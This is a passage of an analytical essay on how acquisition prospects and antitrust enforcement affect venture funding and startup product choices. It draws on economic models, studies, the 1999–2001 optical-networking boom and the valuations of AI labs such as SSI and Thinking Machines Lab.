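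Geography may also explain some of the result. The offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago stayed open, so the comparison group includes startups in the country's main centers of venture capital. If funding grew faster in those cities after 2013 for other reasons, the closures would appear to have reduced funding elsewhere. Zhang checked that state economies had not diverged and that investment had followed similar trends before the closures, but neither check would detect a venture boom that began afterward.

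A study of China found that stricter antitrust enforcement also reduced funding. In February 2021 China introduced antitrust guidelines for online platforms, then took highly visible action against the largest ones. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues) compared 127 industries with 41 others in which Alibaba, Tencent and other large platforms had been heavily involved. Between 2020 and 2022, the monthly number of investments in those 41 industries fell by 22.66% relative to the other 127, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Early-stage funding accounted for most of the drop in investment.

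Rong and colleagues attribute this to investors' uncertainty about which business models the authorities would still accept once a startup grew. The guidelines covered acquisitions and investments, but also exclusive contracts, discriminatory pricing, and the platforms' favoring of their own services, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from losing the platforms as buyers. It also ends less than two years after the guidelines took effect, which may be too early to capture any benefit from weaker incumbents.

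Zhang's findings are compatible with those of Rong and colleagues, because investors can want the authorities to protect a young company from unfair treatment and also want to know in advance which deals and business models will be legal. Neither study isolates the effect of merger control, the part of antitrust law that most directly affects a startup built to be sold.

The stricter US merger enforcement of 2020 to 2023 provides only limited evidence. Broughman and colleagues found that startups responded by staying private longer, not by listing on the stock market. They warn that lower returns could make it more expensive for later startups to raise money, but they don't measure whether this happened. CCIA reported in January 2025 that acquisitions of startups had fallen sharply since mid-2021 and that more startups had closed. But 2021 was a record year for exits, so acquisitions would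 probably have fallen even without stricter enforcement.

The agencies also published new guidelines in 2023 on how they decide whether to challenge a merger. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, Snyder (2026) found no measurable effect of the guidelines on enforcement against high-tech mergers. If that is right, researchers can't use the guidelines to find out how stricter rules affect funding.

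The most direct test would compare startups whose sales fell through because of antitrust objections with similar startups whose sales closed. Jing, writing in ProMarket, says that there is very little systematic research on what happens after an abandoned sale, and that the data to settle the question do not exist. People on both sides cite Figma instead. Adobe agreed to buy it for $20 billion and paid a $1 billion fee when the deal collapsed. Figma went public in 2025 at a valuation of just over $19 billion, and was briefly worth close to $68 billion on its first day of trading.

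Figma's investors did well, but one success can't show how startups usually fare when their acquisitions are blocked. Figma is an especially poor guide to startups without revenue, because Adobe's offer of about 50 times Figma's revenue implies sales of roughly $400 million a year. Jing suggests that venture firms should pay for independent research, since the firms know which startups received offers, which accepted and what happened next.

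### The missing evidence on AI startups

None of these studies isolates AI startups without revenue. They group startups by product, location or industry, so a company with many paying customers can count the same as one with none. Zhang's data end in 2017, Bauer and Prado's in 2020, Koski and colleagues' in 2021, and Rong and colleagues' and Jin and colleagues' in 2022. The studies thus cover almost none of the period in which large companies have competed to buy teams that work on language models.

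Older methods would also miss many of today's deals. A study that counts acquisitions leaves out license-and-hire deals such as Groq's, although these can pay investors just as well. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) shows that minority stakes cause a similar problem. Google has moved from buying companies toward taking small stakes in startups and supporting them in other ways. One program, Google for Startups, made up 57.8% of its investments between 2015 and 2024. A market where Google has bought nothing may therefore contain many startups it supports, which makes it a poor comparison for a market where Google has made an acquisition.

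Total AI funding doesn't show whether acquisitions bring in more venture funding either. AI startups raised $255.5 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is crushing startup valuations for companies that raised before ChatGPT existed*. Three deals, including SpaceX's purchase of xAI, accounted for 67% of that, leaving about $84 billion. If investors became twice as willing to fund seed rounds of a few million dollars for companies like Bun, a total that size would hardly change.

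Recent writing about AI startups contains more predictions than measurements. The Federation of American Scientists argues that license-and-hire deals could reduce venture funding, because a fund that loses a startup's team early loses the chance of an enormous exit. This is plausible for a deal like Inflection's, in which Microsoft paid about a sixth of the startup's last valuation, but much less so for Groq's. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* argues that slow and unpredictable merger reviews make it harder for AI startups to raise money and find an exit. The association represents app developers and is arguing for lighter rules, and its claim needs the kind of comparison that the older studies at least attempted.

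Researchers could make such a comparison by taking the makers of free developer tools that existed when Anthropic bought Bun, recording which of them had revenue, and tracking who raised money afterward. But only a year has passed since that purchase. A short burst of funding could already be visible, but the decline that Koski and colleagues found in older markets took five years or more to become clear and then kept deepening.

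## How the hope of a sale changes what startups build

A possible sale can change what founders do with the money they raise, because a product that appeals to an acquirer may differ from one that appeals to customers. In the extreme case, a company enters a market only so that the firm already there will pay it to leave.

### Being paid to leave a market

Rasmusen (1988) showed in *Entry for Buyout* that this can be profitable even for a newcomer that would lose money as a competitor. The textbook chapter *Entry* (Rasmusen, 1999) gives a numerical example. An incumbent with a market to itself has spent 300 on production capacity, and a newcomer spends the same. If they compete, each earns 299 before counting the 300, so each loses 1. If the incumbent buys the newcomer, it has the market to itself again and earns 1,424, which is 826 more than the two would earn as competitors. If they split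 that gain equally, the price is 299 + 413 = 712, and the newcomer makes a profit of 412.

The incumbent would have made 999 if nobody could enter, so it would like to deter newcomers by announcing that it never buys them. This wouldn't be credible, because once a newcomer has entered, the incumbent is 413 better off if it buys it.

The newcomer's threat to stay and compete must also be believable. It is if

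R > L

where R is what the newcomer would earn from now on by competing, and L is what it would get by closing down. The 300 isn't on either side because the newcomer has already spent it. In the example, R is 299 and L is zero.

A startup with no revenue usually fails this test. It still has to pay its staff, so R is negative and the incumbent can wait for it to run out of cash. Its threat is believable only while investors are willing to keep funding a free product that takes the incumbent's customers.

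The strategy also works badly when many other companies could enter the market. Buying one of them would benefit the incumbent little, so the incumbent would offer a low price. Coding agents have made many kinds of software cheap to build, so a simple application is a poor way to extract money from a large company.

Customers can benefit from such a purchase. In Rasmusen's example, the incumbent ends up with extra capacity and sells more at a lower price. Customers gain 212.5, while the two firms together make 175 less than the incumbent would have made alone. With other numbers, the waste from building unneeded capacity could outweigh the benefit.

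### Staying close to the buyer's product

Many founders choose how far their product should differ from what large companies already sell. Matouschek and Callander (2021) model this choice in *The Novelty of Innovation*. Their key assumption is that a more novel product has a less predictable outcome. In their model, newcomers choose more novel technologies than incumbents do when a sale is impossible, but less novel ones when the incumbent can buy them afterward. The possibility of a sale makes innovation more profitable, but the newcomer makes its product less novel to be worth more to the incumbent.

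Similar products compete hard, so their owners have more to gain by merging. In this invented example, which leaves out risk, the amounts are in millions of dollars:

| | Similar product | Novel product |
|---|---|---|
| Startup's profit if it competes | 10 | 20 |
| Incumbent's profit if the startup competes | 50 | 75 |
| Profit of the merged company | 100 | 105 |
| Gain from merging | 40 | 10 |
| Sale price if they split the gain equally | 30 | 25 |

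A startup that has to compete prefers the novel product because it earns $20 million from it instead of $10 million. If the startup expects to be acquired, it prefers the similar product, which raises its sale price by $5 million.

This can change when many startups want to sell to the same company. Henkel, Rønde and Wagner assume in *And the Winner is... Acquired* that newcomers can't survive on their own, an assumption that fits startups with no revenue plan. Each newcomer chooses between a likely modest success and an unlikely large one. For example, a cautious approach might have an 80% chance of producing something worth $10 million to the buyer, and a radical one a 20% chance of producing something worth $30 million. A lone startup that could charge the full value would choose the cautious approach, because it would expect $8 million instead of $6 million.

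But if ten other startups are being cautious, the buyer will almost certainly have several $10 million products to choose from and can pay next to nothing for any of them. A radical success would still sell for about $20 million, because it is worth that much more than the other products, so the radical approach is worth $4 million on average. The subtitle of the paper's 2015 version calls this "a contest yielding radical innovations".

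A product can also threaten the incumbent so much that a sale adds little. In the model of Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2021), in *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?*, a startup divides a fixed budget between a project that challenges the incumbent and one in an unrelated market. The incumbent buys the startup once the results are known. The startup then puts more into the rival project than it would without a sale if

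M₁ − (E₁ + I₁) > M₀ − (E₀ + I₀)

Here M is the merged company's profit, and E and I are what the startup (the entrant) and the incumbent would earn as competitors. The 1 means that the rival project succeeds and the 0 that it fails, in which case the startup may still have a basic product to sell. Each side of the formula is the gain from merging. Some invented numbers, again in millions of dollars, show how the result can go either way:

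| Result of the rival project | Startup alone | Incumbent alone | Merged company | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Moderate success | 35 | 15 | 80 | 30 |
| Overwhelming success | 110 | 2 | 120 | 8 |

The prospect of a sale leads a startup to spend more on the rival project if it can hope for only a moderate success, because the possible sale makes succeeding more valuable. If success would nearly drive the incumbent out, merging would gain little, so the startup spends more on the unrelated project. In Dijk and colleagues' worked example, the switch happens when a success would be at least 1.9 times as good as the incumbent's product.

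Either shift can help or hurt customers, depending on which project the startup was neglecting. The acquisition also ends competition between the two companies, so customers may be worse off even if the startup chooses a better project. In a follow-up, Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2023), the incumbent can redirect its own research too, which can push a startup with little bargaining power away from the incumbent's market.

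### Improving the leader's technology

A startup with two possible buyers also has to decide whose product to improve. *Antitrust Limits on Startup Acquisitions* (Bryan and Hovenkamp, 2020) models a market with a leader and a weaker competitor. It assumes the leader is so far ahead that any improvement in the competitor's product reduces the industry's total profit by making competition tougher. The leader can therefore always outbid the competitor for the startup, and it won't license the technology afterward.

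*Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy* gives the example of a new smartphone processor. If the leading phone maker already has an equally good one, the invention would only help its competitors catch up. The leader might still buy the invention to keep it from them, but would pay more for one that also improved its own phone. A startup that plans to sell itself therefore has a reason to work on what the leader can use, even if customers would benefit more from stronger competition.

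The conclusion depends on the size of the lead. If the two firms are close, improving the weaker one's product may raise total profits, and the startup can earn more by licensing its technology to both. The model therefore fits data center chips, where Nvidia has a large lead, better than language models, where developers compete more evenly.

Authorities could block the sale or make the leader license the technology to its competitor. In the model, either remedy spreads the technology, gives startups less reason to favor the leader, and lowers the price a startup receives.

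### Projects that need a sale to get funded

All of these models compare what a startup builds for a buyer with what it would have built otherwise. But without a likely sale, the startup might not have raised any money. Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2022) explain in *Shelving or Developing?* how even a project worth more than it costs can fail to get funding.

Suppose a startup needs $10 million to finish its product and has $2 million. The product would earn $12 million in competition with the incumbent. Outside investors would have to put in $8 million and get at least that back, leaving the founders $4 million. But the founders could neglect the product and spend their time on research they enjoy, which is worth $6 million to them. The investors foresee this and refuse to fund it. In general, they will fund the startup only if

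B ≤ Π − (K − A)

where B is what neglecting the product is worth to the founders, Π is what the finished product would bring in, K is its cost and A is the startup's own money.

Now suppose the startup could sell itself for $18 million after finishing the product. The founders would keep $10 million, which would give them enough reason to do the work, and the investors would fund it. But if the incumbent had all the bargaining power, it would offer only the $12 million that the startup could earn alone, and the investors would refuse again.

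A startup with no revenue plan is an extreme case, because it earns nothing without a sale (Π is zero) and investors would not fund it. The possibility of a sale can therefore lead it away from a better product only if the team could have funded a different project.

*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, by Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, reaches a related conclusion in another model, where banning acquisitions never increases overall innovation and may reduce it. Yet Fumagalli and colleagues favor strict review when an incumbent buys a startup before its product is finished, because the incumbent may shelve the product if the added profit wouldn't cover the cost of completing it. Fumagalli and colleagues argue that blocking expensive early purchases would push incumbents toward cheaper startups, which couldn't have continued alone.

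They treat a high price as a sign that the startup could have succeeded on its own. That inference is weak when the buyer mainly wants the staff, as with DNNresearch.

### One team's choice between two tools

Suppose a team has enough money to build only one of two tools for AI coding agents. The first works only with Lab A's agent and would add $60 million to Lab A's profit. The second works with the agents of all three leading labs, would add $40 million to the profit of whichever lab owned it, and would be worth $10 million as an independent business. If only one lab is interested in a tool, the team and the lab split the gain from a sale equally.

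| Situation | Tool for Lab A | Tool for every lab |
|---|---|---|
| No sale is possible | $0 | $10 million |
| Only Lab A is buying | $30 million | $25 million |
| All three labs are buying | $30 million | About $40 million |

The team should build for Lab A only if Lab A is the sole buyer. When all three labs are buying, competition between them makes the general tool more valuable to the team, even though Lab A would gain more from the specialized one. Matouschek and Callander describe this kind of distortion.

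But other labs' customers may never benefit from the general tool. If Lab A is far ahead and a rival's ownership of the tool would cost it $25 million, Lab A will pay up to $65 million. It can outbid the others and keep the tool to itself, as in the model by Bryan and Hovenkamp. An open-source license like Bun's would at least keep the existing code available to everyone.

Building for one lab is also riskier. If Lab A loses interest or builds its own version, the specialized tool is worth nothing, while the general one is still worth $10 million. Let q be the chance of this. When Lab A is the only possible buyer, the specialized tool is better on average if

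30(1 − q) > 25(1 − q) + 10q, which means q < 1/3

A lab with good coding agents could easily have more than a one in three chance of building a simple tool itself. In that case, founders should prefer the general tool even with only one likely buyer. Their investors may disagree, because a $10 million company adds little to a venture fund's returns. If that fallback counts for nothing, the specialized tool looks better at any value of q.

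If the authorities banned sales, the team would switch to the general tool, as long as $10 million covered the cost of building it. If the general tool couldn't pay for itself either, the team would build neither.

### How much startups adapt to buyers

*The Acquisition Option and Startup Innovations* (Warg, 2022) tested whether US venture-backed startups build for buyers by comparing the wording of their patents and trademarks with that of listed companies that might buy them. Where acquisitions had been one standard deviation more common, a startup's new patents and trademarks were 2–4% more similar to the possible buyer's.

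Strong demand for a technology could attract both startups and acquirers, so this doesn't prove that startups were adapting to buyers. Warg therefore also studied US states that began letting their pension funds invest in venture capital. Startups there got more funding. Compared with startups in other states, their trademarks became about 2% less similar to those of possible buyers, and their patents about 4.5% less similar. This is better evidence, and it suggests that founders who can raise money easily worry less about pleasing a buyer.

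The effects are small, but the study covers venture-backed startups in general. Startups that can repay investors only through a sale may adapt much more.

### What buyers do with the technology

A founder who builds for a buyer may expect the buyer to develop the technology further. Patent citations provide some evidence, because each patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (2024), CESifo Working Paper 11025, tracked how often large digital platforms cited the patents they had acquired. The platforms cited these patents more after the purchase, but the effect was no longer significant after a year and a half. The decline was larger for patents in the buyer's core fields and for those in large patent portfolios.

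Other companies did not cite the patents less, so the technology was probably still useful. The buyers may have lost interest in it or finished building it into their products. Acquired staff leaving early could also explain some of the decline.

Citations are an imperfect measure of a buyer's effort, since a buyer can improve software for years without patenting anything. The study also covers only patented technology, and in Warg's sample, 22% of venture-backed startups had a patent.

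*Being acquired and innovation* (Alezra and Berquier, 2024), which covers all industries, found that acquired companies' patent output fell by 27.2%, or 23.4% after accounting for closures. The chance that a company stopped patenting rose by 10.3 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the loss if the same engineers went on inventing under the buyer's name. Acquired companies were also 8.6 percentage points more likely to close, but when a closing date was missing, Alezra and Berquier usually assumed that the company had closed on the day of the sale.

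Acquired companies had patented more in their early years than other companies. They may have patented more to attract a buyer, or buyers may have chosen the most inventive companies.

A sale doesn't seem to stop outsiders from building on a startup's patented work. Zili Yang compared completed technology acquisitions with deals that fell through for unrelated reasons (summarized in Clancy 2025, *Innovation Job Market Papers 2025 (1/2)*). Other companies cited a firm's patents more after a completed deal, and young companies were no less able to build on them.

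Users of a free product may be more likely to lose it after an acquisition than users of a paid one. Paying customers give the owner some reason to keep a product running, while closing a free one can save money immediately. Benkert and colleagues mention Zenly, a map app with more than 15 million daily users, which its parent company shut down because it was unlikely ever to make a meaningful profit.

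## What happens when the market matures

The models in the previous section assume that a large company wants to buy. That becomes less likely as a market matures, which here means that four things have changed:

| What changes | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|
| Buyers have built or bought what they lacked | Some buyer will value the startup above its stand-alone value |
| Rival startups have become alike | The price will cover the failures, because buyers can shop around |
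| Customers have had time to start paying | The startup can prove its value before it has sales |
| Investors demand higher returns | The price will cover the failures, because it now has to be higher |

The assumption that the authorities will allow the deal depends less on how mature the market is, though a buyer that has become dominant may attract more attention, as Nvidia has over its deal with Groq.

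A few extra startups can sharply lower the acquisition price for all of them. Suppose three large companies each need a speech-recognition team and would pay up to $50 million for one, but nothing for a second. If only two startups have such a team, the three companies bid against each other and the price approaches $50 million. If four do, one will be left without a buyer, so each has a reason to undercut the others. The price then falls toward stand-alone value, which is close to zero for a startup with no revenue plan. The price also falls this way if there are only two startups but two of the three companies build the technology themselves.

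A lack of revenue also becomes stronger evidence against a startup over time. Suppose 30% of startups in a field are good, meaning they have something customers will pay for. In the field's first year, perhaps 20% of the good startups and 5% of the others have revenue. A startup without revenue then has a 27% chance of being good, only slightly below the 30% average. Five years later, perhaps 90% of the good startups and 30% of the others have revenue, so a startup without any has only a 6% chance of being good.

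Higher required returns matter most for startups that take a long time to sell. An investor who wants 25% a year needs to get back about three times the investment after five years, roughly the median wait for an acquisition. At 35% a year, the investor needs 4.5 times. A startup valued at $20 million would then have to sell for $90 million instead of $61 million, before accounting for dilution.

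### Humane's sale to HP

Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, built the AI Pin, a small device that people wore on their clothes and spoke to instead of using a phone. It raised more than $230 million, mostly before it had sold anything. Investors had seen impressive demonstrations, and the founders' work at Apple suggested they could make a popular device.

The Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus a monthly subscription. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and Humane sold only about 10,000. In May, Bloomberg reported that Humane was seeking a buyer at $750 million to $1 billion. In February 2025, HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software, its patents and much of its staff. HP did not take on the Pin, and Humane switched off its online services ten days after the announcement.

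Even if all $116 million had gone to investors, they would have got back about half their money. With standard liquidation preferences, the founders' shares would have been worth nothing, although HP gave the founders jobs.

Humane might have sold for more before it launched the Pin, when buyers had to judge the device from demonstrations rather than from sales and returns. Any startup whose value depends on expectations has an uncomfortable incentive to delay its product, because a release helps only if customers like it. But a startup that never releases a product needs investors who will keep funding it while it waits. Humane still had some value after the Pin failed because HP could use its staff and patents, though the sale price was far too low for the amount invested.

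### The optical-networking boom

Around 2000, investors in optical networking, which carries phone calls and data through glass fiber as pulses of light, learned how quickly buyers can disappear. Lucent, Nortel and Fujitsu dominated the market for the equipment that phone companies used to organize this traffic. Fiber Optics Online's *Optical Networking Space Rocks with $7.4 Billion in Cisco Acquisitions* cites a forecast that sales of this equipment would grow by more than 60% in 1999, to $7.3 billion. Cisco, the leading maker of internet routers, wanted to enter the market and often bought companies for technology it lacked. In April 1999 it agreed to pay $445 million in shares for two networking startups, according to Internet News' *Cisco Acquires Two Networkers for $445 Million* (1999). In June it bought the chip company StratumOne for about $435 million, five months after taking a minority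 stake, according to Internet News' *Cisco Systems Acquires Semiconductor Firm* (1999).

In August 1999 Cisco agreed to buy Cerent, a two-year-old company whose only product was a device that fit more traffic onto an optical fiber. Cisco agreed to pay 100 million of its own shares, worth about $6.9 billion, which made Cerent its most expensive purchase up to then. CNN Money (1999) reported that Cerent had 287 employees and had lost $29.3 million in six months on sales of $9.92 million. The price was therefore about 350 times Cerent's annualized sales, or $24 million per employee.

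Cerent got this price because it could plausibly have gone public instead. The Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case *Cerent Corporation* explains that Cerent had turned down an offer from Cisco four months earlier and then filed for an IPO. Several other unprofitable optical companies had just done extremely well on the stock market. Cisco came back with nearly twenty times its first offer, which must have been around $350 million. Cerent's technology can't have improved that much in four months, so most of the increase came from what stock market investors might have paid.

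Cisco also had a good business reason to buy. Its announcement, Cisco (1999), cited analysts who expected the market the company was entering to reach $10 billion in 2002. One phone company had already ordered $25 million of Cerent's equipment. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that few market leaders would be cheaper and the deal was reasonable given what Cisco was getting.

Other equipment makers then paid billions for companies that had even less to show. These are four of the best-known deals, all paid for in shares:

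| Startup | Buyer and date | Price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerent | Cisco, August 1999 | $6.9 billion | Cisco sold its product for more than a decade |
| Monterey Networks | Cisco, August 1999 | $500 million | Cisco dropped its product in April 2001 |
| Xros | Nortel, March 2000 | $3.25 billion | Nortel wrote down its value in 2001 |
| Chromatis | Lucent, May 2000 | About $4.5 billion | Lucent closed it in August 2001 |

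Computerworld's *Cisco Goes Shopping for Optical Gear* (1999) noted that neither of Cisco's two purchases had ever made money. Xros and Chromatis had no revenue. Their buyers expected phone companies to need much more capacity, and each feared a competitor would own the equipment that provided it.

But the phone companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber, and traffic grew too slowly to fill it. Better optical equipment added to the surplus by letting each fiber carry more. When lenders stopped lending, the phone companies cut their orders. Williams Communications, whose network business had placed the $25 million order with Cerent, filed for bankruptcy in April 2002.

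Cisco's sales fell by about 30% in a single quarter in early 2001. The company wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory and cut about 8,500 jobs. Nortel wrote off about $12 billion in goodwill, the amount it had paid for companies beyond the value of their assets. Buyers had been paying with their own shares, so the fall in share prices also took away their means of payment. Cisco had bought 18 companies in 1999 and 23 in 2000, but only two in 2001.

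Many optical startups that had raised money at the peak were still developing their products. They could no longer go public, and the companies they had hoped would buy them were firing their own engineers. Those that survived long enough to sell often got very little. Procket Networks, a router startup once valued at $1.55 billion, sold its assets to Cisco in 2004 for $89 million.

Even investors in a successful company could lose most of their gain by waiting to sell. Cisco split its shares in March 2000, so the 100 million shares it paid for Cerent became 200 million. They were worth about $16 billion at that month's peak and less than $1.8 billion in October 2002. Some of Cerent's owners will have sold early and become very rich, but any who kept their shares until October 2002 were left with about a quarter of the announced price.

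In March 2000, Jim Collins, a management writer and co-author of a well-known book on long-lived companies, criticized startups of this period in "Built to Flip", an essay for the magazine Fast Company. He complained that founders no longer thought they had to build a lasting company, and that a good story and a rough version of an idea seemed to be enough to make them rich. Technology shares peaked that month, which made the essay look prophetic.

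Collins's essay is mainly about what makes work worthwhile, and it doesn't settle whether building a company to sell it is a bad investment. Cerent sold quickly for an enormous price and still gave Cisco a product that customers wanted for years. The investors who lost money had mostly copied the approach after prices rose, and their startups would need buyers in 2001 or later.

### The price an investor needs

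Cerent's first investors bought in when the company was worth very little. An investor who enters at a high valuation needs a much larger exit to make the same return. If there is no special payment from liquidation preferences, the required sale price is

required price = m × V ÷ s

where m is the multiple the investor wants, V is the post-money valuation when the investor buys, and s is the fraction of the investor's original stake that remains after dilution.

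An investor who enters at a $5 billion valuation and wants to triple their money needs the company to sell for $15 billion if their stake isn't diluted. If the company sells a fifth of itself in each of two later rounds, the investor keeps 64% of their original stake, and the required price rises to $23.4 billion.

At least five companies have paid $15 billion or more for a venture-backed startup:

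| Buyer | Startup | Price | What the startup had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | WhatsApp, 2014 | $19 billion when announced | About 450 million users and a little revenue |
| Walmart | Flipkart, 2018 | $16 billion for about 77% | One of India's largest online stores |
| Nvidia | Groq, 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Chips already on sale (license-and-hire deal) |
| SpaceX | xAI, 2026 | About $250 billion | AI models, a social network and the same controlling owner as SpaceX |
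| Google | Wiz, 2026 | $32 billion | Thousands of business customers |

SpaceX's purchase is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would pay, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. All five startups had some revenue. WhatsApp came closest to having none, but it had hundreds of millions of users, and investors had valued it at about $1.5 billion in its last funding round before the sale.

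Three of the five deals have happened since December 2025, so buyers may be getting used to such prices. The largest technology companies are also worth far more than in 2014. But an investor who invests at a $5 billion valuation is still relying on a buyer to pay a price that only a handful of companies have paid, and none of them has paid it for a startup with no sales.

A high valuation is less dangerous when the investor only wants to avoid a loss. Suppose the investor paid $500 million for a tenth of a company that has raised $1 billion in total, all with standard liquidation preferences of equal rank. Any sale between $1 billion and $5 billion returns the $500 million. The investor can therefore badly overvalue the company and still get the money back, as long as it sells for at least what it has raised.

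### AI labs that have no product

Several AI labs have recently raised money at prices like this because of who founded them. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with three other prominent researchers to build AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In December the company announced a seed round of $1.2 billion, more than the median value of companies that went public in 2025.

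*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that Discovery Loop has 43 people and has built its own software for storing code, scheduling computers and running AI agents. The agents have completed more than 5,000 attempts to improve the company's models and systems. Discovery Loop has shown early results to a few companies, but *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that its commercial plans are undefined and its valuation is undisclosed.

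If the investors bought a fifth of Discovery Loop for their $1.2 billion, its post-money valuation is $6 billion. Even without dilution, they would need a sale at $18 billion to triple their money, or about $420 million for each of the 43 employees. Nvidia's deal with Poolside came to $55 million per person hired. At that rate, a deal for Discovery Loop's team would total about $2.4 billion. A standard liquidation preference would return the investors' $1.2 billion and leave the other half for the founders and staff.

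A sale of the team could therefore limit the investors' losses, but it is unlikely to be what they are hoping for. If the researchers took jobs elsewhere instead, the investors would not have even that protection. Vinod Khosla, whose firm co-led the round, saw how well a sale to a large company can go when he was an early backer of Cerent, but Cerent's investors did not start at a valuation of several billion dollars.

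Flapping Airplanes, a research lab founded in late 2025, is trying to train AI with less data and computing power. In *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the lab raised $1 billion in October at four times its January valuation. If the $6 billion includes the new money, the January investors' shares are now worth about 3.3 times what they paid, and the October investors would need a sale at $18 billion to triple their money.

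Safe Superintelligence (SSI) shows how far a valuation can rise without a product. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers who sold DNNresearch to Google, co-founded it in June 2024. IT之家's Chinese news report *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) puts its value at about $5 billion that September, when it had ten employees, and $32 billion by April 2025. Investors who entered at $5 billion had by then made about six times their money on paper, while those who entered at $32 billion need a $96 billion sale to triple theirs.

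SSI had no revenue in July 2026 and no plan to sell products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that its first product might be close. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy SSI and, after Sutskever refused, recruited his co-founder Daniel Gross.

Refusing an offer makes sense if the founders and investors expect to build one of the world's most valuable companies. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. Investors who bought into SSI at a $32 billion valuation and lost half their stake to dilution would get back about 20 times their money if SSI became that valuable. A 5% chance of this would be enough to break even on average, even if every other outcome returned nothing. For investors who bought in at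 $6 billion, a chance of about 1% would be enough.

This is the best explanation for these rounds, and it makes them a different bet from the one on Bun. The investors are buying a small chance of a dominant company, with a possible sale of the team as a fallback. It is much harder to judge whether the chance is as large as 5%. If investors paid SSI's price for twenty similar labs, one would have to become as valuable as Anthropic just to return their money. One lab's success could also make it harder for the others to succeed, because they would compete for the same customers, researchers and chips.

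Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, before it had released anything. Customers can now judge its first AI model, which came out in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) explains that anyone can download the model or adapt it on the company's platform, Tinker.

In September, Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, traces these figures to Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, which had told its own backers about the talks. In a Russian report, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, Стаценко writes that in early November the lab was still preparing the round and had lost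 a third of its team, some to Meta.

At a $40 billion valuation, the 2025 investors would have made up to 3.3 times their money on paper. An investor who enters at $45 billion, including the new money, would need the company to be worth $135 billion for a similar return, and no independent buyer has ever paid that much for a startup. The departures also make a rescue less attractive. Meta has already hired people from the lab without paying the lab's shareholders, and a buyer interested mainly in the team would now get fewer of its founders.

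### How investors postpone an exit

When neither an IPO nor a sale is available at the right price, investors can still get some cash or keep the company going. They can, for example, sell part of their stake in a tender offer. Suppose an early investor paid $40 million for shares that are now priced at $200 million. Selling a fifth of them recovers the $40 million, and the investor can wait to sell the rest. Employees can sell some shares too, which gives them less reason to leave or press for an IPO.

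The company usually gets no new money from such a sale. If it buys the shares with its own cash, its runway shortens.

A venture firm whose fund is nearing the end of its life can raise money for a new one, called a continuation fund, which buys shares from the old fund. The old fund's investors can take cash or move their stake to the new fund. The same firm manages both funds.

Suppose an old fund owns 10% of a startup last valued at $10 billion, and a new fund buys the stake at a 20% discount, for $800 million. The sale gives the old fund's investors a way to get paid, but the startup is no closer to finding a buyer. The new investors have bought in at an $8 billion valuation and need the startup to sell for $24 billion to triple their money.

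The venture firm is also on both sides of the sale. It should get a high price for the old fund and a low one for the new, and it can earn fees from the new fund for years. Outside bids make the price more trustworthy. The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 that would have required an independent opinion on the price or the value of the assets, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2024. Investors in the old fund therefore have to protect their own interests, often with much less information than the firm has.

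A large company can also keep a lab going by investing in it. Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI in July 2026, and SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Several outlets put the investment at $5 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in both SSI and Discovery Loop.

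Nvidia can accept a higher valuation than a venture fund can, because a lab may spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $3 billion and the lab uses $2 billion of it to buy chips that cost Nvidia $600 million to make. Nvidia earns $1.4 billion on the chips, so the shares effectively cost it $1.6 billion. This assumes the lab would not have bought the chips anyway, which is plausible for SSI because it previously relied mainly on Google's chips.

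Such an investment raises the value of the earlier investors' shares without giving them any cash. It may also make a sale less likely. SSI agreed to work with Nvidia on its current and future computing systems, so Nvidia gets some of the benefit of SSI's expertise without buying the company. Nvidia also got a rare look at SSI's secret research before investing. A company that already has access to a startup's ideas and a share of its future profits has less reason to pay $96 billion for the rest.

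Lucent and Nortel also financed their customers during the optical boom, by lending phone companies money to buy Lucent and Nortel equipment. The loans increased sales while the phone companies could still borrow elsewhere, but caused heavy losses when those companies failed. Nvidia is buying shares in AI labs instead of lending to them, so it doesn't depend on regular repayments. But if other investors stopped funding the labs, Nvidia could lose money on its shares at the same time as it lost chip orders.

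### The market in late 2026

Large companies are still buying startups, evidently because they still lack things they want. Nvidia spent almost $19 billion in total on Hugging Face and on Poolside's technology and staff, and Carta counted more startup acquisitions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier first half.

Buyers have become more selective. Anthropic walked away from Decart, and TensorZero closed despite heavy use. Demos and simple connecting tools are now so cheap to make that many startups probably look alike to buyers. Pierre and Conductor had paying customers when they found buyers in November, unlike Bun a year earlier.

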